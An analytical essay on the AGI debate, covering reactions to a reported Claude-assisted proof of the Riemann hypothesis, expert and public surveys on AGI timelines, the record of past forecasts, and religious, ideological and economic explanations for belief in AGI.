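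Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran further checks. The main theorems relied on only three standard axioms, and someone who rebuilt the whole project on an isolated computer got an identical exported proof file of 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

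Alpöge's note claimed that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many news stories repeated this. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said the claim had been a joke and apologised. The code was real, but much of it was unnecessary. Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November.

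### What was still open in December

When the proof came out, the mathematician Daniel Litt called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. Rubinstein then explained the main argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by a very high power and yet can't be very large. With ordinary numbers, the same reasoning shows that a non-negative whole number below 1,024 must be zero if it is divisible by 1,024.

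Others produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, largely with AI, and by 1 December no independent reviewer had gone through them in full. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page paper, "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans". It set out the core of the argument without the technical detail, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). If Holtz's account holds up, it will have answered the complaint that nobody can follow the proof within about two weeks.

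The company Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions, but its version assumes three outside theorems, and nobody had yet confirmed that it states them correctly. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a rival proof without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo's draft runs to 940 pages and is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready.

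The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) was right to separate the prize from the proof's correctness. By early December, there was little doubt that the proof was correct.

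The proof seriously weakens one of the objections in the *Nature* article, that language models are "stochastic parrots" which only recombine patterns in their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. The training data contained no proof for Claude to copy. Alpöge says the argument brings together ideas from all over number theory, so it could still be described as recombining existing mathematics, but we call it a discovery when a person finds a combination that everyone else has missed for 167 years.

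### "A rather strange kind of superintelligence"

Elon Musk thought the proof settled whether superintelligence had arrived. On 22 November he announced on X that it undeniably had, and welcomed everyone to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that the post didn't name the model he meant or give specific evidence.

Yann LeCun replied the same day, asking why, if we have superintelligence, we don't have cars that can drive themselves anywhere. He repeated his comparison with teenage learners and pointed out that companies have billions of hours of recordings to train on. He added that robots still can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without any training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that he called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

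Other users answered that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis carry paying passengers. Both points are fair, and they make LeCun's driving example look rather weak. The taxis operate only in certain areas, but so do many human drivers. His point about robots is much stronger, because no robot could be left in charge of an ordinary house for a day, while many eight-year-olds could at least find themselves something to eat.

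Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as intellect that greatly exceeds people's in virtually every field. One proof can't establish that, so Musk was wrong on the evidence he had. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a better argument for a similar conclusion. He called proving the hypothesis the greatest intellectual feat in history, and reasoned that a machine capable of it has enough raw intelligence for nearly anything people do. He wrote that it still lacks know-how and context in other fields, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

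That inference would be a good one about a person, because human abilities tend to go together. A woman who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly learn to run a small business. But the inference assumes that what is hard for us is hard for machines, and even a pocket calculator easily does arithmetic that we find hard. Understanding AI suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

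Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the narrower but more worrying conclusion that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That includes mathematics and much of the work of improving AI, but not planning a wedding. If he is right, a machine could become dangerous while LeCun's complaint about the eight-year-old remained true.

### What the two sides disagree about

Most people in this argument accept the same results but disagree about two things that are easy to confuse.

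The first question is whether such uneven ability counts as general. Chen and his colleagues think it does, since people are uneven as well and nobody can do everything. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks AI has overtaken us in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours", which doesn't imply that it has overtaken us in the others. LeCun is unimpressed by its abilities in those other areas.

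More evidence could narrow this disagreement. Under the *Nature* article's definition, a machine must be able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, so it matters a great deal which ones it can't. Failing only at something trivial wouldn't matter, but a machine that couldn't remember on Thursday what its manager told it on Monday would lack an ability that nearly every job depends on, however many theorems it had proved. I think the article makes a good case for written work that takes an hour or two. The case is much weaker for work that goes on for months, and it hardly applies to manual work.

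The second disagreement is whether performance is enough to show human-level intelligence. Brockman thinks it plainly is, and Chen and his colleagues consider it the only evidence anyone has ever had about other minds. Vannacci and Maudlin want to know how the machine does it. No benchmark can settle this, and neither can a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof is also output. An employer deciding whether to replace her accountants has no reason to care who is right, but the question matters far more to someone deciding whether a machine understands what it says or could deserve to succeed us. A robot that could do everything an eight-year-old does would probably satisfy LeCun, but Maudlin would still want to know how it worked.

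## What experts and the public expect, and how past forecasts fared

In early October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said it already had, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. These figures carry some weight because researchers know the subject better than most people, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded and who chooses to reply. Earlier forecasts have also been badly wrong, some too early and others too late.

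### The early polls

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near his field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results. The most common answer was that computers would need more than 50 years to match an adult's intelligence, and almost nobody expected it within ten. At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, 41% of those who voted said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Most respondents in these polls therefore don't fit the old joke that experts always think AI is 20 years away.

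Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be an even chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wrote to four groups:

| Group | Replies | Median year | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
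| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| People at conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The median date across all 170 replies was 2040. The AGI conference group, whose members sent 72 of the replies, had the same median. The most cited researchers gave 2050.

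### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run four larger surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences. It asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's. It also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. It tells respondents to consider only what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

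| Survey taken | Respondents | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI to perform all tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the single year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Most respondents apparently had not expected those systems.

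AI Impacts published the latest survey results only in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of the recipients replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey probably included too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The answers also date from 2024, so they record what researchers thought before GPT-5 and the developments that followed it.

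### How the wording changes the answer

In the 2024 survey, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every job were 56 years apart, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a similar gap in 2023 and could not fully explain it. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think harder about physical work.

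Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which they would give machines a 50% chance, which was 17 years away on average. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away on average. Grace and colleagues did not know which was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

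The published date also depends on a calculation. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]/n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's estimate of the chance that the machines will arrive by year t, and so on for all n respondents. The survey's headline result is the year in which F reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance by 2042 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the survey would report 2042, although two of the three think that the machines probably won't have arrived by then. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows how much such choices matter and suggests reporting a range, which shows the respondents' uncertainty much better than a single year does. For the 2023 survey, the range would run from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

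Questions about danger have similar problems. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Other researchers estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and can't be more likely, so many respondents evidently had no settled estimate.

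### Who answers

The audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question about extinction. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend, though the wording had also changed slightly and AI had improved between the two surveys.

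Researchers' expectations also differ by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models before anybody else. They also work for, and often own shares in, firms whose value depends on rapid progress, and the interviews can't separate these two influences.

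Many sceptics cite a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that most researchers outside AI companies doubted the companies' main strategy, but not that they thought AGI was far away, because a researcher can believe that a new idea is necessary and still expect somebody to find it soon.

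In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it would arrive within five years or already had. These figures add up to 118.4%, so at least 18.4% of respondents must have given both answers. For superintelligence, 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But with only 103 respondents, each figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

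### Forecasting panels and Metaculus

AI researchers are not necessarily good at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

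These dates sound much later than those from Silicon Valley, partly because the definition is demanding. The AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. An AI that did the work of an average accountant, lawyer and programmer would not count.

The institute has also had trouble reporting its own questions. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, said that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outdoes any software engineer. A reader objected that the experts had instead been asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best described the world. Someone could be certain that 23% would say so and also that they would be wrong. The institute changed the wording of its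 report.

Anyone can post forecasts on the website Metaculus, which combines them. Its main question about general AI requires a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car from its instructions. In December 2024 the median date was 2031. The model car requirement may keep the question open long after AI has mastered office work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power both gave central estimates in the 2030s.

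### What the public expects

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would advance beyond human control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 85% of the chatbot users in the survey also found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

A Politico poll of 2,100 American adults, taken on 13–15 September 2026, found that 63% saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% thought the risk significant and 26% thought it moderate. The total appears to be ten points higher than a year earlier, but someone who puts the danger at one in ten could truthfully call it both real and unlikely. The poll also began the day after Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown.

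People's general hopes for AI vary just as much from survey to survey. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found far less optimism than the Pew Research Center had a year earlier, among both the public and people who work in the field:

| Survey | Experts or practitioners who expect AI to do good | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, 2025 | 56% | 17% |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* | 33% | 10% |
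| Forecasting Research Institute | 57.5% | 42% |

The surveys used different questions and samples, so we can learn little from comparing the rows. The public is gloomier than the experts in every survey.

Fewer polls cover what people want. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in developing advanced AI and 31% favoured continuing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe or never built. This question is closer to the issue of succession, but many of these people might accept a safe superintelligence under human control and still object to one that took humanity's place.

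The large surveys of AI researchers don't help much with succession either. AI Impacts uses human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so its results can't show how many researchers would accept replacement by a worthy machine. Researchers also disagree about speed. In the 2024 survey, 34% thought faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% preferred slower progress. By October 2026, nearly 40% of the Cybernews sample wanted to slow the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The samples differ, and events between the surveys, including the attack on Hugging Face, may also have affected the results.

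### The optimists' record

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave an audience of management scientists a ten-year forecast he had made with his colleague Allen Newell. They expected a computer to become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and they expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. A program proved a theorem that mathematicians cared about in 1996, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, both about 30 years later than forecast.

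Simon made a worse forecast in 1965, when he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he said he had been misquoted. Both men were among the best-informed people on the subject at the time, but Michie's much more cautious colleagues made more accurate forecasts.

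Ray Kurzweil judged that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, rated only a little over 40% of a similar list true or mostly true. Another group of volunteers rated more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 simply false. His mistakes were often about how people would live, such as the prediction that most text would be dictated by 2009. He has also said since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Many experts found that absurd at the time, but some now expect it sooner.

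### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of amateurs, and predictions that had already failed were much like those still pending. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill at predicting when AI would arrive. This is unsurprising, because forecasters can't practise on repeated arrivals of AGI.

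They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", which the writer Kevin Kelly named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. For each forecaster of known age, Armstrong and Sotala calculated roughly

D = predicted year of AI − (year of birth + 80)

If the law were true, most values of D would fall just below zero. Kurzweil, born in 1948, comes close, with D = 2029 − 2028 = 1. But the group's values were spread over many decades, with no cluster near zero. A wish to live forever may have influenced some individuals, but it doesn't explain the general pattern.

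The study mostly collected predictions that people had chosen to make in public, and these people may be more confident than their colleagues. Surveys partly avoid this problem. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for machines that could do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, so these researchers were not simply repeating "20 years" each time.

### The sceptics' record

Forecasts of slow AI progress have failed just as clearly. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They predicted a score of 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal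 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025.

In spring 2026, the newest panel of experts and superforecasters predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success on METR's software tests by the end of the year. Both groups' median forecasts were about three and a half hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

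In December 2025 the mathematician Emily Riehl wrote that AI had far to go before it could solve problems like hers with formal proofs. 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025) describes how, within days, a program proved a version of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for about 30 years. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of Erdős's problems, noted that the solution was short and fairly easy, so it was weak evidence against Riehl's view, but much stronger evidence came the following autumn.

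### Forecasts of the Riemann proof

Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought AI would need 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof of the hypothesis in the 2040s. Their forecast was 2035 just before Levent Alpöge and Claude announced a proof in November. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

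There was also little visible progress to warn them. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had got any closer to a proof. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a full proof within a 40-day window, it gave a figure of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

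Some of these forecasts were less wrong than they look. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users rarely update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 but gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030. The question also required the AI to work independently, which Claude did not do. Metaculus user isinlor's question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), set no date, and its combined forecast in November 2025 was 38%.

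Tao was right about the general trend. In late 2025 he told Live Science, for its article *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would soon work through thousands of conjectures and solve many of them, perhaps including a few famous ones. Less than a year later, OpenAI released hundreds of results.

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it happens, since one in ten such events should. It is more worrying that forecasters have so often missed in the same direction on tests of mathematics and software. But they can also overcorrect. Within days of the Riemann proof, the odds on a betting market that someone would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

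Optimists still tend to be wrong about whole jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, but hospitals are still hiring them. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which few researchers would say came true. It also quotes Amodei's prediction that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that is still a year away.

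The same forecaster can therefore underestimate AI's progress on theorems, which a computer can check, and overestimate its progress in hospitals, where radiologists also deal with patients, insurers and lawyers. The sceptics' failed forecasts are a good reason to expect more surprises in work that a computer can check, but a weaker reason to expect AGI by a particular date.

### Hassabis changes his mind

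Demis Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast over ten months. In December 2025 he said AGI could still be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In May 2026 he suggested about 2030, possibly sooner, and by October he was saying two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, according to Tom's Guide.

His forecast date drew closer by more than the ten months that had passed, so he must have changed his mind, or at least what he was willing to say. Part of the reason seems to be progress with AI agents, which he sees as practice for AGI. His surprise is informative because he runs one of the few companies that could build AGI. But he has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject seriously, so his forecast may be a little early.

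His phrase raises another difficulty. A careful forecaster should not be able to predict which way she will revise her forecast. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that next year's news will raise her estimate of AGI by 2030 to 60%, and an even chance that it will lower it to 20%. Her estimate today should then be

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

A forecaster who is sure that good news will raise her estimate to 60% should already be at 60%. Likewise, if Hassabis expects to keep moving his forecast date closer, he should move it closer now. A few revisions in one direction can be honest responses to a run of surprises, but a long series suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly.

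This series of revisions doesn't show that AGI must come even sooner than 2028. Simon and Minsky were also impressed by recent progress, but that progress hadn't solved the hard parts. Similar revisions by other company leaders add little evidence, since they're all watching the same models and one another. Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg, by contrast, has given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 since about 2011, when hardly any of today's evidence existed. If he is right, it will be hard to tell how much he owed to insight rather than luck.

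## Why the belief spreads

Shane Legg has said that he got his 2028 date for AGI by reading Ray Kurzweil and extrapolating the growth of computing. That is a reason for believing in AGI, whether good or bad. Sociologists, scholars of religion and journalists more often ask what causes the belief, and why it caught on among these people at this time. Some say that AGI serves as a religion, or that an ideology brought the belief into AI companies. Others say that promising AGI raises money, or that believing in it is comforting. These explanations could all be partly true even if AGI is coming.

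### Religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known comparison in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI". He read Moravec, Kurzweil and others alongside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the saved would have bodies that never decayed. The futurists were impatient with the body's limits and expected machines to create a "fantastic paradise" (Geraci, quoted in Thelot's 2026 *The AI Apocalypse*). Some hoped to live in it as software. In Geraci's account, they trusted evolution rather than God to bring this about.

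Thelot divides the common story into six steps:

| Step | In religion | In talk of AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soiled state | The world is fallen | Bodies wear out and minds are limited |
| Prophecy | A great change is coming | AI will free people from their bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine and collapse | Mass unemployment and upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil fight for the world | A superintelligence with the wrong goals could end humanity |
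| Intervention | God or a messiah saves people | A few researchers make the machine safe |
| Utopia | A kingdom of peace | Abundance, space travel and digital immortality |

Nick Bostrom accepts roughly the whole list. But Yudkowsky expects no rescue if companies carry on as they are, and Guillaume Verdon wants the utopia but doesn't take the risk very seriously. The table fits the debate partly because it combines the views of people who disagree.

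Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings less important for policy, but that doesn't follow. Thelot's own example of a non-religious version is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. A real asteroid warning would have the same plot, and governments would still need to know whether the asteroid was going to hit.

The timing also counts against the comparison. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming among the ways people have expected technology to destroy civilisation. It finds no such fears in the early Industrial Revolution, when Europeans were far more devout. The nearest Victorian equivalent was intellectuals' worry that coal would run out. A defender of the religious explanation could reply that people needed a substitute only after they stopped going to church. That may be right,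 but a theory that would fit whether or not devout people had such fears explains very little.

Interviews are better evidence than similar plots. The sociologist Stef Aupers spent four months in Silicon Valley in 2001 and interviewed about 40 people in computing, an experience he describes in the Social Science Research Council's *The future of the religious past*. "Everybody who wants to become a god will become a god!" one programmer told him. A software designer in Sunnyvale expected people to treat AIs as their ancestors had treated spirits, by bargaining with beings too complicated to understand. Aupers draws on the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who thought that magic arises when people can neither understand nor control something powerful. Neural networks fit that description quite well. But a programmer who says that software has "a spirit of its own" may mean it no more literally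 than a sailor who calls a ship "she". Aupers admits that the evidence is anecdotal and that this techno-religion lacks a long tradition, institutions and settled doctrines.

The anthropologist Beth Singler, who has studied ordinary users as well as enthusiasts, collected Twitter posts by people who said they had been "blessed by the algorithm", in one case after getting an empty row of seats on a long flight. Many were presumably joking, but Singler argues that their posts still portray AI as a power that grants favours. Her recent book describes new religious movements formed around AI.

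The journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff for her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, and the conviction of both those who were hopeful about AI and those who feared it struck her as quasi-religious. In 2023 she and Charlie Warzel had reported in *The Atlantic* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. At a retreat for the company's leaders, he burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with bad intentions. Sutskever had already done some of the most important research on neural networks, so he also had technical reasons for his belief.

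Actual worship of AI has attracted few people. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future. According to Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he told the American tax authorities that it would promote the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its funds, about $172,000, to a civil rights fund. Its balance had not changed since 2017, which suggests that it was not very active. In November 2023 he announced that he was reviving it and that a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

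Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks Roko's Basilisk has been more influential. A user called Roko posted this thought experiment on LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future AI tries to bring itself into existence sooner by torturing everyone who knew it was possible and failed to help build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it for years because he thought the idea could upset people, but the ban isn't evidence that many of them believed it.

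Epstein expects readers to object that such people are half joking. He answers by citing Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, who says the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. Cannon is sincere, but he has added technology to a religion he already had, so he is a poor example of someone who has replaced religion with AI.

People also use the comparison as an insult. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate in spring 2026. Yudkowsky, an obvious target of the remark, had condemned the attack. Suzanne van Geuns, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wisconsin, objects to using the comparison this way. In the Social Science Research Council's *Beginning the intelligence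 age*, she writes that trying to rescue dupes "usually obscures more than it reveals", and she would instead use "secular religion" as a sign of where to look.

Van Geuns looks at how one age is supposed to hand over to the next. In 1904 Francis Galton hoped that eugenics, a word he had coined, would become a religious orthodoxy of the future and take over religion's work of guiding people. Altman describes the society that earlier generations built as "scaffolding" for further progress. Van Geuns notes that the new handover is unusually literal, because companies train their models on everything people have written and then sell access by subscription. Her point about ownership holds whether or not the models ever equal a brain.

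The comparison with religion fails most clearly on evidence. AGI requires nothing supernatural, and researchers changed their forecasts by 13 years after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4. The belief has also caught on in China, where few believers grew up with the Book of Revelation, though they could have adopted the belief from people in California.

### Ideology

The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru offer a more specific history. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists expect people to merge with technology and spread through the universe. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time they have. Longtermists treat improving the far future as a key moral priority. The argument runs roughly like this:

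1. The seven movements overlap in their ideas, members and donors.
2. They grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and kept some of its attitudes.
3. They share the goal of a society of enhanced or digital people spread across space, and AGI is the way to get there.
4. People from these movements helped to found and finance the leading AI companies.
5. So these ideologies explain much of why AGI became the industry's goal.

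DAIR, Gebru's institute, hosts a summary of the argument, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Torres lost their evangelical faith and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate" from transhumanism.

The evidence of overlap is good, since people from the Extropian email list influenced OpenAI's founders, and effective altruists were among Anthropic's early backers. People who are hopeful about AI and people who fear it also imagine the same future. Lawfare, discussing a book by the science writer Adam Becker, says that people such as Kurzweil and Yudkowsky either hoped humanity would use AI to turn stars into resources or feared that AI would use humanity as a resource.

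Many of the people Torres and Gebru describe reject the label "TESCREAL". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan asks whether the term is informative. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many people who work on AI safety think AI could kill everyone, or make everyone immortal and build a shell of machinery around the sun. Brennan thinks this disagreement is too large to put both views under one heading, but concedes that the groups have a lot in common, since "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran".

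Torres agrees about the Lutherans and calls the disagreement a family dispute. But the label covers both people who want to stop AGI and people who want to hurry it, so we can use it to predict only that someone will think AGI is important, not what they will do about it. The philosopher Seth Lazar also complains that the theory is highly polemical and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that some anger is reasonable when a movement is powerful and dangerous.

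The eugenics claim has a true basis, because Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. Van Geuns thinks the link is too common to prove much. A century ago eugenics was ordinary science, and much of statistics developed alongside it. Galton, for example, helped invent the correlation coefficient, which neuroscientists use to calculate brain scores. There are good reasons to distrust some brain scores, but Galton's politics is not a good reason. To show that eugenic ideas still do harm, a critic has to find them in what people now believe or build.

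In its summary of the paper, Globaia notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. This sensible caveat limits the theory. Ideology explains why a handful of people started companies to build AGI when almost nobody else would, but it explains much less about the thousands of researchers who joined later, or about Alibaba, which could see that AI was making rivals rich. The founders' beliefs also didn't always have the effects they wanted. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that the people most vocal about existential risk did as much as anyone to speed the industry up, which Yudkowsky, for one, would not have intended.

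### Promises that raise money

Sociologists have studied how promises affect technology since long before ChatGPT. Harro van Lente described the process in 1993, and in 2006 he, Mads Borup and colleagues surveyed the field that had grown up around it, the sociology of expectations. Its central idea is that a forecast can help to bring about what it describes:

1. Researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable.
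2. Funders and companies adopt the promise as a target.
3. The target becomes a requirement. Researchers must work towards it to get money, and rivals dare not ignore it.
4. The work delivers some of what the researchers promised, which makes a bigger promise believable.

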